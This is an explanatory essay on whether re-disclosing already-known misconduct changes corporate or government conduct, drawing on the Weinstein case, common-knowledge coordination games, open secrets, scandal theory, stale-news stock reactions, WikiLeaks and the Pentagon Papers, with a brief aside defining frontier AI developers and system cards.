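# Does Disclosing Misconduct That Is Already Known Change Policy or Corporate Conduct?

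## What it means to disclose something already known

Leaks, whistleblower reports and newspaper exposés often concern wrongdoing that somebody already knew about. Colleagues may have watched it happen, a regulator may have had a file on it, or a newspaper may have briefly reported it years earlier. Known misconduct is wrongdoing that some relevant people knew of, or could have read about, before the disclosure in question. Governments and companies sometimes change course when the old facts come out again and sometimes don't, and people disagree about why.

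The fall of the American film producer Harvey Weinstein is a familiar example. On October 5, 2017, the New York Times published an article by Jodi Kantor and Megan Twohey on allegations against him of sexual harassment and unwanted physical contact going back nearly three decades (reprinted in full by The Pulitzer Prizes, 2018). Weinstein apologised for causing pain and, through a lawyer, denied many of the accusations. That evening, according to Fortune (2017), all but one of the directors on a conference call voted in effect to fire him. The company first announced a leave of absence, then dismissed him that Sunday (Los Angeles Times, *Movie producer Harvey Weinstein is fired from his company*, 2017).

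Much of this was already known inside the company. Dozens of current and former employees told Kantor and Twohey that they had known of inappropriate conduct while they worked for Weinstein. In March 2015 an Italian model, Ambra Battilana, went to the police about him, and the tabloids covered her complaint prominently. Later that year an employee named Lauren O'Connor sent executives a long memo about harassment, and the board heard of it by email. One director, Lance Maerov, wanted an outside lawyer to investigate. Weinstein settled with O'Connor, she withdrew her complaint six days after sending it, and the inquiry never took place. Two years later Maerov and three others signed the company's statement attributing Weinstein's dismissal to "new information about misconduct".

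### Known to whom?

People often say of such cases that "everybody knew", as the screenwriter Scott Rosenberg did when he apologised for his own years of silence (Gajanan, 2017, *‘Everybody F–king Knew’*). Here the people who knew were assistants, some directors and a good part of Hollywood. The public did not know and was shocked by the story, as the management scholars Hussain and Tangirala point out in *Why Open Secrets Exist in Organizations*. The insiders did not all know the same thing either. The philosopher Sam Berstler notes in *The Structure of Open Secrets* that Rosenberg claimed only that people knew of a pattern of overly aggressive behaviour, which is much less serious than the rape that women were describing to the Times within a month of the first article.

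A fact can be private, mutual or common knowledge. It is private knowledge when only one person or a small circle knows it, such as when a bookkeeper notices a colleague padding his expenses and tells nobody. It is mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it but may not know that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each think nobody else knows. If one of them says aloud that the instructor will be late, the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on indefinitely.

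An open secret is a fact that most of a group knows but its members do not openly acknowledge. For example, a mother and son come home to find the father passed out among bottles, clean up around him, and never mention it, even when it happens again. Berstler uses the term more strictly, for cases where the group has common knowledge of the fact and a social rule forbids acknowledging either the fact or the rule itself.

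Announcing a fact everyone already knows can still let people learn something new, as a puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Two diners both have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so each knows that at least one of them is messy. The cook announces exactly that and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped her face. At the first ring neither moves, since each sees that the other is messy and assumes the cook means her. Each can then reason that if her own face were clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce, realised that the cook meant her, and wiped her face. Since the other diner didn't, each concludes that she is messy too, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have learned anything from the other's stillness, because a diner who saw only a clean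 face would have had no reason to suspect herself.

People seem to draw this kind of inference without any training in logic. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed participants videos of two security guards who both see a coffee spill, either in plain view of each other or each hidden behind a bookshelf. They asked whether it was justified to credit the guards with a belief nested 18 levels deep (he knows that she knows that he knows, and so on). When the guards had seen each other, 89.5% of participants agreed. When they had not, 17.5% did, though strictly nobody should have. De Freitas and colleagues call the second situation "private knowledge", but in the terms used here it is mutual knowledge. The experiment measured what observers infer about other minds, not whether anyone then acts against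 a wrongdoer.

Wide knowledge of a problem inside an organisation may make a complaint less likely. In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) proposed that employees behave like bystanders at an accident, each leaving it to someone else to speak. They ran three studies, two of them behavioural experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. According to a summary by the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019), each employee was less willing to raise an issue when several knew of it, even after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe and thought speaking up would help. If this is right, the silence of dozens of people who knew about a matter is poor evidence that it was trivial.

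### What a disclosure can add

When the bare fact is old, a disclosure can still supply several things that were missing:

- Proof. Kantor and Twohey read legal records, emails and internal documents, among them a $100,000 settlement from 1997 with the actress Rose McGowan.
- Scale. One complaint is a dispute between two people. At least eight settlements, and similar accounts from women who had mostly never met, are much harder to explain away.
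- Evidence that leaders knew. The email about O'Connor's memo placed the matter before the board in 2015.
- A named witness. The actress Ashley Judd had told her story to *Variety* in 2015 without identifying the man. In 2017 she named him.
- An official admission, in which the accused or some authority confirms the charge. Weinstein's apology went part of the way, though he did not say what he was apologising for.
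- Simple publicity, which turns what people separately know into something they all know the others know.

The Times article did most of these at once, so the Weinstein case is a weak test of any single one. For instance, it does not show that publicity alone is enough. Battilana's 2015 complaint had publicity, a named accuser, a police report and, according to press accounts, a secret recording. But prosecutors declined to bring charges, Weinstein told his directors that she had set him up, and he kept his job. The tabloids lacked the 2017 article's scale, documents, and evidence about the board.

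The route of a disclosure matters as well as its content. In a leak, someone passes confidential material to outsiders without authorisation, often anonymously. A whistleblower is a current or former member of the organisation who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. O'Connor reported inside the company, but she could also have gone to a regulator. A press investigation collects material from many sources, usually including leaks and whistleblowers, and the reporters vouch for the result. Mandated disclosure is information the law requires an organisation to publish about itself, such as a listed company's accounts.

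These routes reach different people, and an inside report may reach only people who already know. MIT's *Why open secrets are a big problem* (2024) describes an employee who reports the misbehaving head of an office to a manager. The manager never denies the problem, but he avoids addressing it and hints that she could get in trouble for raising it again.

The law draws similar distinctions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of EU law, separates internal reporting, external reporting to the competent authorities, and public disclosure. It also permits member states to let authorities close a repeat report that contains no "meaningful new information" compared with an earlier one, provided that the authority has concluded its procedures on the earlier report and no new legal or factual circumstances justify a different response.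 Rumour and press coverage do not count as an earlier report, so an authority cannot use this rule to close a first report because the misconduct was already widely known in the industry.

### What counts as an effect

Substantive change means the conduct itself stops or becomes rarer. A formal rule, such as a new statute or a binding regulation, is a different result, and its worth depends on whether anyone enforces it. A sanction is a penalty for a particular person or company, such as a fine, a prosecution or a dismissal. Weinstein's dismissal was a sanction, and it is little evidence of how other producers behaved afterwards.

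Some responses change the rules on paper but not the conduct. After the Battilana episode, Maerov pushed through a code of behaviour with detailed language on sexual harassment. When O'Connor's memo arrived soon afterwards, the company still held no inquiry. Displacement is harder to spot, because the exposed conduct does fall while similar conduct grows elsewhere or in another form.

A disclosure can also lead to tighter secrecy. Most of the women who settled with Weinstein accepted confidentiality clauses, and his company's staff worked under non-disparagement agreements, which forbid employees to criticise the company. An organisation that has just faced exposure has good reason to seek more of these clauses and agreements.

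Complaint figures are an unreliable guide to changes in conduct. *Trends in Sexual Harassment Prevalence and Recognition During Intern Year*, a survey of 4,178 American medical interns, reports that the share who experienced harassment fell from 62.8% to 54.6% between 2017 and 2023, while recognition of it as harassment rose from 8.6% to 18.4%. In a hospital with the same trends, complaints could rise even as harassment became less common.

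### Why effects are hard to establish

People remember the Weinstein story because it brought him down. Nobody keeps a register of exposés that had no effect, so a collection of famous cases will overstate how often disclosure works. Some attempts to expose Weinstein have themselves been forgotten. One was the Battilana coverage. In another, the reporter Ronan Farrow took the story to NBC News in 2016, but the network turned it down, according to *New York Times publishes bombshell investigation into allegations against Harvey Weinstein* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2019).

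There were other pressures too. Accusations of sexual misconduct had already ruined the careers of the comedian Bill Cosby and of Roger Ailes and Bill O'Reilly at Fox News. Weinstein had also lost influence. *Harvey Weinstein is finding that few in Hollywood want to be on his side* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) described a company in financial difficulty, losing the awards-season spotlight to richer rivals such as Amazon and Netflix. The company directors who dismissed him in 2017 probably had less to lose than they would have had ten years earlier. Had the article about his misconduct been published in 2007, it might have harmed him only briefly.

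The participants' own accounts do not settle the question, because each has an interest in claiming credit. By citing "new information", the directors could appear to have acted as soon as they learned the facts. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured the Times and the *New Yorker* for "spurring a worldwide reckoning". Both statements may be sincere, but neither measures the disclosure's effect.

Surveys disagree about how sexual harassment changed around the time of #MeToo. For *Women at work*, Keplinger, Johnson and colleagues (2019) surveyed 250 working American women in September 2016 and another 263 in September 2018, before and after the #MeToo movement that followed the Times article. The share who reported sexual coercion (bribes or threats to obtain sex) fell from 25% to 16%. Unwanted sexual attention also fell. Gender harassment, such as sexist remarks, rose slightly. Keplinger and colleagues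 interpret this as a backlash, but it could equally be displacement. The pattern was reversed among the medical interns. *Trends in Sexual Harassment Prevalence and Recognition During Intern Year* reports that gender harassment fell from 61.0% to 51.7%, while coercion of women rose from 2.3% to 5.5%. The two groups differ in occupation and period, so both results could be correct. Neither study isolates the effect of disclosure. Keplinger and colleagues surveyed different women each time, with a presidential election and mass protests in between, and the intern figures begin in 2017, the year the article was published.

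There is no comparison group. If coercion had fallen by five points over the same two years among women whom #MeToo never reached, only four of the nine points would be due to the movement. No such group existed in the United States, because the movement reached everyone at once. A good comparison therefore needs disclosures that hit some organisations and not other, similar ones, or that hit them at different times for reasons unrelated to their conduct. It also needs someone other than the accused to count the misconduct before and after, over a long enough period and in enough places to detect displacement. For known misconduct, a further requirement is the hardest to meet, which is that the facts stay the same while the publicity or the audience changes. The Weinstein disclosures of 2015 and 2017 don't meet it, because the second contained much more information.

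### Audience, leverage and dependence

Three conditions may explain why some of these disclosures work. The first is the audience, which must include people who did not know or who can no longer act as if they did not. The second is leverage, meaning that those people can penalise the wrongdoer or withhold something it needs. An organisation has little reason to stop while it still benefits from the conduct. The third is dependence, since a disclosure is weaker the more the discloser needs something that the accused controls, such as pay, access or legal release.

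The Weinstein case shows all three. Once the story was public, filmmakers who had lived with the rumours threatened to pull their projects, and people close to the company told the Los Angeles Times that it could not survive if he stayed. Two years earlier, O'Connor, a young employee, had complained to the company and written, "The balance of power is me: 0, Harvey Weinstein: 10."

The same conditions apply to companies that build artificial intelligence. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or investigates its incidents, usually with access that the developer grants and can withdraw. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's report on its safety tests of a model, so the public's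 main account of a product's faults often comes from the company that sells it.

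## The case that publicity works without new facts

Publicity may change behaviour even when everyone it reaches already knew the facts. Many people who object to misconduct will act against it only if others do too. A director might be willing to join four colleagues in voting to dismiss a chief executive, but refuse to be the only one who does. He doesn't know what his colleagues would do, and more proof against the chief executive won't change that, but hearing the accusation in the same room as them might.

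### Acting only if others act

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe bases this argument on coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part in something only if others do. In his example, two colleagues are at opposite ends of a packed bus when an acquaintance shouts from the pavement to invite them both for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. The invitation fails if one of them is asleep, but also if both hear it and neither knows that the other did. Even if the man at the back sees his colleague look up, he may stay on the bus, because she may not know that he heard and so may stay on herself. If their eyes meet as the acquaintance shouts, these doubts disappear and they both get off.

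Chwe applies the same reasoning to governments. Egypt held the price of a loaf of bread constant for nearly thirty years, and when Anwar Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. The authorities later shrank the loaves gradually and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each person could notice that her own loaf was smaller but couldn't tell how many others had noticed. Chwe offers this as an illustration, and people may also have stayed calm because a gradual change is easier on a household budget than a sudden one.

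Whether people know that others have the same information matters more here than how many people have it. During the 1996 US Republican primary, a firm working for Bob Dole made more than ten thousand telephone calls to Iowa voters attacking a rival's tax plan. Dole's spokesperson defended the calls by saying they matched the campaign's television commercials. Chwe replies that a person who got a call had little idea whether anyone else had, whereas a person watching a commercial knows that others are watching it too. Similarly, fifty employees who hear an incriminating memo read aloud at a staff meeting know that their colleagues have heard it too, which they might not know if each had read it alone.

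Invented numbers make the logic easier to check. Suppose that five directors each know that their chief executive falsifies safety records. A director who moves against him gains 4 if enough others also act. If they don't, the chief executive survives and takes his revenge, and the director loses 6. Doing nothing is worth 0. Let p be the director's estimate of the chance that enough others will act. On average, acting is then worth

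4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6,

which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.6.

Suppose each director found the records on his own and doesn't know who else has seen them. He thinks there is a 50% chance that enough of his colleagues know. Even if every colleague who knew were certain to act, p would be 0.5 and acting would be worth −1, so he does nothing. The other four reason the same way, so nobody acts, though each would be better off by 4 if all five did.

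Telling people privately that others know doesn't help much. Suppose an anonymous letter tells each director that the other four have seen the records, and each believes that he alone received one. He still thinks the others are unsure what their colleagues have seen and won't act, so he doesn't act either.

Now suppose the auditor reads the safety records aloud at a board meeting. The directors learn nothing new about the records, but each sees the others hear them. If each now puts the chance that enough others will act at 80%, acting is worth 2, and all five vote to dismiss the chief executive.

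The same meeting can also end with nothing done. If each director expects the others to do nothing, p is 0, acting is worth −6, and doing nothing is everyone's best choice. The auditor has removed any doubt about whether the others know, but they might still be loyal or frightened. A board that ignored a similar report two years ago has good reason to expect the same again. If the reading raises each director's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.55, it changes their beliefs but not their behaviour. If a failed vote is worth −16 to a director instead of −6, he needs p to exceed 0.8, and the estimate that was enough before is now too low.

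Publicity can also unite people against the side it was meant to help. Chwe cites Michel Foucault's account of public executions, which the authorities staged to terrify the crowd but which sometimes gave the crowd a chance to free the prisoner. Similarly, when a whistleblower's accusation comes up at a staff meeting, the rest of the staff can side with the boss if the first three people to speak do.

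Chwe distinguishes coordination problems from free-rider problems, in which each person prefers to leave the effort to others, whatever the others do. Directors who profit from the falsified records, and expect to go on profiting, do not want to act, so an announcement would not move them. The argument therefore applies only where a group of people already want the misconduct to stop and are waiting for one another. Such groups exist, and their members can be badly wrong about each other's views. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed that most whites in their area did.

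### Why nobody inside makes the announcement

People who know about misconduct rarely speak up, which is puzzling if a few words at a meeting can have such a large effect. Fear of retaliation is part of the reason. Berstler argues that groups also enforce silence through social norms, and that the norm around an open secret is unusually hard to challenge.

A rule against mentioning known misconduct can't be discussed without breaking it, though most rules of silence can. A family that has agreed not to argue about politics can debate whether to drop the agreement without violating it. But a colleague who says "around here, we don't talk about what he does to the assistants" breaks the rule she is describing. Even a loyal manager breaks it if he announces that the firm won't tolerate such accusations, because he admits that there are accusations. Anyone who argues that the norm is harmful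 therefore violates it, and risks punishment before anyone has considered the argument. Berstler quotes a whistleblower who had offered to keep quiet, resign or transfer if her boss would discuss the issue with her: "But he wouldn't do it, and he wouldn't talk about not doing it."

The silence does practical harm. Berstler imagines Ethan, a senior member of a production staff, who keeps female actors away from a predatory star. Ethan can steer a drunk woman across the room at a party, but he can't say why he wants the star dismissed. If he knows of a second victim and a colleague knows of a third, neither can easily tell the other. Over time, people who hear only denials may begin to doubt what their colleagues know, or even what they know themselves. Newcomers work out the unspoken rule and follow it to prove that they belong. Some people come to value the secret because knowing it marks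 them as insiders.

People can refer to misconduct without openly acknowledging it. Berstler describes a scene from *The Assistant*, a film about a thinly disguised version of Weinstein's former company, Miramax. A young employee tries to report her boss to human resources. The official talks her out of it, then tells her as she leaves that she has nothing to worry about: "You're not his type." He confirms her suspicion without openly acknowledging the misconduct. Writers also slipped jokes about Weinstein into the television comedies *30 Rock* and *Entourage*, which let audiences understand the charge without obliging anyone to respond to it.

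Berstler argues that acknowledging something means treating the current conversation as one in which it is true. MIT's article on her work gives the example of an office party where the chief executive chats with staff about films as though they were all equals. Everyone knows they aren't, but they keep up the pretence until somebody mentions the year-end bonuses.

Chwe's and Berstler's accounts are hard to combine. In Chwe's, an announcement works by turning mutual knowledge into common knowledge. In an open secret as Berstler defines it, the group already has common knowledge, so an announcement has to work by ending the pretence, which lets people openly give the misconduct as their reason for acting. The directors in the example might all know that they all know, and still expect one another to act as if they didn't. A newspaper report makes that harder to do, which raises p. Real cases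 probably involve both mechanisms, because years of pretending can partly erode common knowledge.

Ending the pretence may also be difficult. Berstler notes that press reports described the financier Jeffrey Epstein's hiring of underage girls for sex as an open secret in Palm Beach. He kept his place in high society even after a 2007 plea deal led to his name going on the sex-offender registry, a formal acknowledgement by the state.

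### Why each employee waits for another

Employees in the voice bystander studies were less willing to raise a problem when several of them knew about it, which offers a more ordinary explanation for silence. Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) describes the first of the three studies, a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company. The survey can't establish the cause on its own, since widely known problems may be the hardest to fix, but the other two studies, both experiments, found the same pattern under more controlled conditions.

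The publicity argument holds that wider knowledge helps people act, but here it made each person less likely to act. (Hussain and Tangirala call such issues "common knowledge", but they mean that many employees know of them, which is closer to mutual knowledge.) The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Dismissing a chief executive takes several people, whereas telling management about a fault takes only one, and everyone would rather someone else did it.

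A second invented example shows how having more witnesses can make a report less likely. Suppose that everyone gains 4 if at least one employee reports a problem, but anyone who reports loses 1 of that gain. An employee is then equally well off reporting or waiting when she thinks there is a 75% chance that somebody else will report. If there are two employees and both behave alike, in equilibrium each reports with a probability of 75%, and the chance that neither does is about 6%. With ten employees, each reports with a probability of about 14%, and the chance that nobody does more than triples to about 21%, even though none of them is afraid or unconcerned.

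So the same ten people might fail to report a problem and still be ready to act together once somebody has reported it. If so, a public disclosure matters partly because it does the reporting that each of them was leaving to the others. The studies didn't test whether people will act together after a report. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* provides some indirect support. It used repeated surveys of people in their daily work and an experiment to study how employees react when a co-worker speaks up. Observers tended to feel inspired and then to speak up themselves. The research covers speaking up at work in general, so it may not carry over to accusations against someone powerful.

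However, another Maryland Smith article, on open secrets at Tesla and elsewhere, suggests that online rumours can hinder reform at companies with bad cultures. Rumours increase the number of people who know, which reduces each person's sense of duty. They also tend to lack the shared moment that Chwe's argument requires, because readers of an anonymous post can't tell which colleagues have read it.

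### Scandals about things people knew

In *On Scandal*, the sociologist Ari Adut defines scandal as "the disruptive publicity of transgression" and argues that the seriousness of the wrongdoing is a poor guide to whether a scandal will follow. Even a well-known offence causes no scandal if nobody publicises it, and unproven allegations can cause an enormous one. The Whitewater affair began with unproven charges of real-estate fraud against Bill and Hillary Clinton and led indirectly to the president's impeachment over something else.

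Adut's best-known case is Oscar Wilde. Londoners knew and gossiped about Wilde's attraction to men long before 1895, while he was the star of the literary and social scene. The authorities rarely enforced the laws against homosexuality, and other men known to be attracted to men reached some of the highest positions in society. But when Wilde was tried in 1895, the courts convicted him on what Adut calls legally inferior evidence. He served two years in prison for consensual acts and died in exile without money. London's tolerance had apparently depended on not having to discuss the matter in public.

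Wilde started the publicity himself by suing the Marquess of Queensberry for libel. *The blackmailer and the sodomite* (2016) recounts that the Marquess had accused him of "posing as a sodomite". Wilde lost the suit, the Crown prosecuted him in two further trials for gross indecency, and he went to jail on May 25, 1895. Publicity alone may not explain this outcome. According to the same paper, the prosecution persuaded the jury that Wilde's offence was much worse because it involved two young blackmailers who also worked as prostitutes. London society had known about Wilde's inclinations in general, but the trials supplied details of particular acts with particular men as well as an audience, much as the Weinstein article did.

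The Wilde case is also a reason to be wary of treating publicity as a form of justice, since Wilde was ruined for consensual sex that the authorities usually ignored. Adut's theory predicts when people will react to an offence but does not cover whether they should.

Adut's French example is closer to the misconduct of governments and companies. In twentieth-century France, most politicians depended on illegal money, fairly openly, and hardly anyone made an issue of it until the late 1980s. During the 1990s, investigators placed at least 900 elected officials under examination for corruption, including 53 former or sitting ministers and a former prime minister. On Adut's account, the reaction changed while the politicians kept doing what they had long done.

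But in those years publicity came together with legal power. The people who brought down the grandees were mostly low-ranking judicial officials who could open investigations. Adut sees scandal as a weapon that such people use in conflicts among elites. That is plausible, and it means the French case can't show what publicity would have done if the people using it had no legal powers.

### Old news and share prices

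Financial markets offer a cleaner test, because prices show the reaction to the minute and it is sometimes possible to show that the news was old. In May 1998 the New York Times ran a Sunday article about two experimental cancer drugs that had shrunk large tumours in mice. Shares in EntreMed, the small biotechnology company behind the drugs, had traded at $12 on the Friday. On Monday they reached $85 and closed at $51.81, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. The company's chief financial officer, Nelson Campbell, said the article had made more people aware of the research and that there were no new scientific findings.

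The news had come out more than five months earlier, when the journal *Nature* published results on one of the drugs, and newspapers including the Times covered it then. The shares rose 28% to $15.25, but had lost that gain by the Friday before the Sunday article. Repeating the news in that article added about $40 to the price, compared with about $3 when it first came out. The shares were still closing above $30 three weeks later.

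Here the facts stayed the same while the publicity changed, which wasn't true in the Weinstein and Wilde cases. But this still isn't strong evidence for common knowledge in particular. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times that people got overexcited once "the public" saw the phrase "cure for cancer", which suggests that many buyers were hearing of the drugs for the first time, so the article was new information to them. Others may have bought because they expected everyone else to buy, which would be closer to Chwe's mechanism. The share price doesn't show how much of the buying came from each group.

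EntreMed was also an extreme case. The finance scholar Paul Tetlock studied stale news about listed companies more generally and found that share prices respond to it less than to fresh news, and that part of the movement tends to reverse over the following week. This suggests that repetition does move investors, but that part of their reaction is a mistake.

### Reactions that fade

None of these reactions is a change in conduct. Buying a share takes a few minutes, might make a profit and offends nobody powerful, so it is a poor guide to whether a director will vote against her chairman. Even a sharp fall in a company's share price only puts pressure on the people who run it, and they can wait if the price recovers within a week. Public outrage is also only pressure, and leaders can wait for it to fade. Sceptics argue that this happened with the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the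 Vietnam War leaked in 1971, which caused an uproar while the war went on.

The best reply is that some decisions need only a short burst of attention and are hard to reverse afterwards. A board that dismisses someone in the week of a scandal seldom takes him back when coverage fades. Weinstein's company dismissed him three days after the article appeared. The French investigations had a broader effect. By the end of the 1990s the judiciary had won relative independence from the executive, so later politicians faced a stronger judiciary even after coverage had ended. However, Adut's figures count officials under examination, so they measure sanctions and inquiries and do not show whether the flow of illegal money stopped.

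The reply is much weaker for misconduct that an organisation repeats every day. The five directors need to coordinate only once to remove a chief executive who falsifies safety records, but keeping the next one honest requires continued checking, which people drawn in by the scandal probably won't do. If publicity without new facts does reduce repeated misconduct, the effect should appear in counts of the misconduct itself, such as the number of safety violations at workplaces after a regulator publicises violations it had already recorded.

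## The case that exposure changes little or entrenches the conduct

Sceptics expect exposure to do very little to reduce misconduct, for two independent reasons. Some say that a lack of information is rarely why misconduct by governments and companies continues, so more information won't stop it. Others say that exposure can make things worse, because the people responsible find a justification, change the law or defy their critics.

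### WikiLeaks and the effects nobody could find

In 2010 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, released a video of an American helicopter crew killing civilians in Iraq, followed by hundreds of thousands of American military and diplomatic documents. According to the legal scholar Mark Fenster in *Bullets of Truth* (2019), WikiLeaks's founder, Julian Assange, predicted that disclosure would bring down corrupt political orders, because conspirators who feared exposure could no longer communicate with one another.

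The results were much smaller. Another legal scholar, Alasdair Roberts, called talk of a new era of transparency "vastly overwrought", according to Pacific Standard's *WikiLeaks Has Not Ushered in New Era of Transparency*. In research summarised in *Why WikiLeaks' bid for radical transparency failed* (2012), Roberts argues that the leaks were less substantial than many people thought and that technology alone can't bring about radical transparency. One difficulty is the volume of secret material. Heemsbergen (2016), in *From Radical Transparency to Radical Disclosure*, points out that WikiLeaks distributed hundreds of thousands of state documents while hundreds of millions more stayed secret.

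Tunisia is the best candidate for a case where disclosure had a large effect. American diplomatic cables describing corruption in the president's family circulated there weeks before an uprising drove the president from power in January 2011. But Tunisians had known about the corruption for years, and the protests began after a street vendor set himself on fire over his treatment by officials, so nobody can say with confidence how much the cables contributed to the uprising.

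This difficulty is the subject of Fenster's *Disclosure's Effects*. Under American law on government secrecy, judges and officials are supposed to weigh the good a disclosure would do against the harm. They can only do this if disclosures have effects that someone can estimate. Fenster tests this by looking for effects of the WikiLeaks releases on military operations, diplomacy, information sharing between agencies, the American public and other countries. He concludes that the effects could not be predicted and are hard to identify even afterwards. In a published response, *Balancing and the Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information*, Papandrea takes him to be arguing that the balancing is impossible.

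Fenster's argument challenges predictions that disclosure will cause disaster as much as predictions that it will bring reform. After one of the military releases, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, told the Senate that a review had so far found no sensitive intelligence sources or methods compromised.

However, "we can't tell what the effect was" is a weaker claim than "there was no effect". *Disclosure's Effects* also covers events only up to December 2011, about a year after the first cables came out. Fenster's later book, *The Transparency Fix*, goes further, arguing that neither catastrophe nor significant political change followed the WikiLeaks and Snowden disclosures. Fenster (2014), in *The Implausibility of Secrecy*, adds that government secrecy often fails anyway, partly because senior officials pass flattering secrets to friendly reporters. If so much already gets out, a dramatic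 leak will often tell attentive people what they could have worked out.

### Reforms agreed before publication

Protess, Cook and colleagues (1992) found in *The Journalism of Outrage* that events rarely follow what they call the Mobilisation Model, in which reporters publish an exposé, the public gets angry, and officials give in. Many investigative reporters believe that reform happens this way.

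They could test the Mobilisation Model because journalists told them about investigations before publication, which gave them time to survey people before and after. They followed six American investigations from the first idea to the eventual policy outcome. The investigations that moved public opinion most did not lead to the most reform, as they should have if the model were right. Kramer, in *Looking at the impact of investigative journalism*, a review of the book, notes that policy could change whatever the public thought, and that an outcry could lead to no change.

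The timing also didn't fit the model. In most of the six cases, officials announced reform proposals before the journalists had finished publishing. In many of them, reporters and officials had worked together on the policy agenda during the investigation, which Protess and colleagues call "coalition journalism".

An earlier study by several of the same researchers had similar findings. In *Media and agenda setting*, Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983) built an experiment around a single media event. The event made both the public and government policymakers see the issue as more important. But Cook and colleagues attribute the change in policy to collaboration between journalists and government staff, not to the shift in public opinion.

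Suppose a reporter is investigating clinics that bill the government for treatment they never gave. She calls a legislator's aide, who already has a drawer full of complaints about the same clinics. He gives her documents, and she tells him when the story will run. The aide drafts a bill three weeks before the story appears, and the legislator announces it, along with a hearing, on the day of publication. Readers are furious, and their anger seems to have produced the bill.

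The example also shows the limits of the finding. The aide had the complaints for years and did nothing until the reporter called. Officials in the six cases seem to have treated the exposés as a chance to look like part of the solution instead of part of the problem, and they had that chance only because someone planned to publish. Reform also went faster in all six. Protess and colleagues therefore have good evidence that reform doesn't need an angry public, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't need publication, since an official who announces a reform because a series is about to run is still responding to publicity.

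The findings of Protess and colleagues also call for caution because they come from only six cases, and the journalists were all willing to share unpublished work with academics. The study counts new laws, regulations and administrative changes as "substantive" results, though these may not reduce the misconduct. Daily Maverick's *Measuring journalism’s impact* (2024) reports that growing attacks on journalism have made it much harder to get governments to respond to exposed wrongdoing. Officials have less need to join a coalition with reporters if they can call them liars instead.

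### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, quietly commissioned a history of American involvement in Vietnam, which ran to seven thousand pages and covered four presidencies. Daniel Ellsberg, a former government contractor, risked prison to leak it to the New York Times because he wanted to end the war. The Times began publishing it on June 13, 1971. Ellsberg then gave it to the Washington Post, and within two weeks seventeen more newspapers had it, according to UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?*

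Some of what the Pentagon Papers contained was new to the public, including evidence of covert American-backed raids on North Vietnam before the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, which Lyndon Johnson had presented as unprovoked aggression. But the general charge that the government had misled the country about the war was years old. The Miller Center's *Nixon and the Pentagon Papers* quotes the historian John Prados, who says the papers showed that antiwar activists' criticisms were right and differed little from what officials had argued among themselves. Readers who already opposed the war mainly learned that the government had privately known their criticisms had merit.

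The war continued for another year and a half after the Pentagon Papers were published. Richard Nixon kept withdrawing troops, as he had since 1969, but he also mined North Vietnam's harbours in 1972 and bombed Hanoi heavily that December. The United States signed a peace agreement in January 1973. Nieman Lab credits Ellsberg with accelerating a shift in public opinion against the war, but most Americans were already telling pollsters that sending troops had been a mistake. In his article *Wikileaks*, Roberts allows that the papers may have contributed to the withdrawal and to the stronger Freedom of Information Act of 1974, but thinks it would be foolish to call them even the main cause.

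The leak had a much larger effect on Nixon, even though the study ended before he took office and mostly embarrassed his predecessors. He feared that his own secrets would come out next, including the bombing of neutral Cambodia and the Chennault Affair, in which his 1968 campaign had secretly encouraged South Vietnam to stay away from peace talks. The Miller Center's *The Pentagon Papers* explains that he blamed the leak on a conspiracy of three former defence officials, Paul Warnke, Morton Halperin and Leslie Gelb. He was wrong, but the historian Ken Hughes says in the University of Virginia's *‘Blow the Safe and Get It’* that Halperin and Gelb knew something about both secrets.

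On June 14 Nixon responded by telling his chief of staff to get journalists to write stories discrediting Gelb, the Los Angeles Times reported in 1999, when the government released the tapes of his conversations. Three days later he ordered his aides to burgle the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, though they never did. History News Network's *You could blackmail LBJ* notes that this is the only break-in he can be heard ordering on the tapes declassified so far. The White House also set up a secret unit, the Plumbers, to stop leaks, and its first assignment was to break into the files of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Two of the men behind that burglary, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, went on to organise the 1972 Watergate burglary, and Nixon resigned in August 1974.

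So the Pentagon Papers helped bring down Nixon, whom they barely mentioned, because he committed crimes out of fear after their publication. His weakened position may in turn have affected the war. In the summer of 1973, with Nixon weakened by Watergate, Congress cut off money for any further American combat in Indochina, which made it very hard for him to resume bombing when the peace agreement broke down. Nieman Lab adds that the most lasting effect of the Papers may have been on the New York Times, which had been solidly pro-establishment.

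This history is bad evidence that disclosure has no effect, but it fits Fenster's view that nobody can predict the effect. Ellsberg hoped to persuade the public and Congress to end the war. He could not have planned on Nixon's reaction, and a calmer president might have been content to see his predecessors embarrassed.

### Slow effects and invisible ones

People who investigate wrongdoing for a living often reply that the sceptics judge the results too soon. Mike Hudson, an editor at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, told the Tow Center that real change can take many years to appear. He also said that governments announce action plans and then fail to carry them out, which is a reason to distrust quick results. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files* also describes impact as slow. It adds that journalism needs support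 from civil society groups to have an impact, which partly concedes the sceptics' point that information alone isn't enough.

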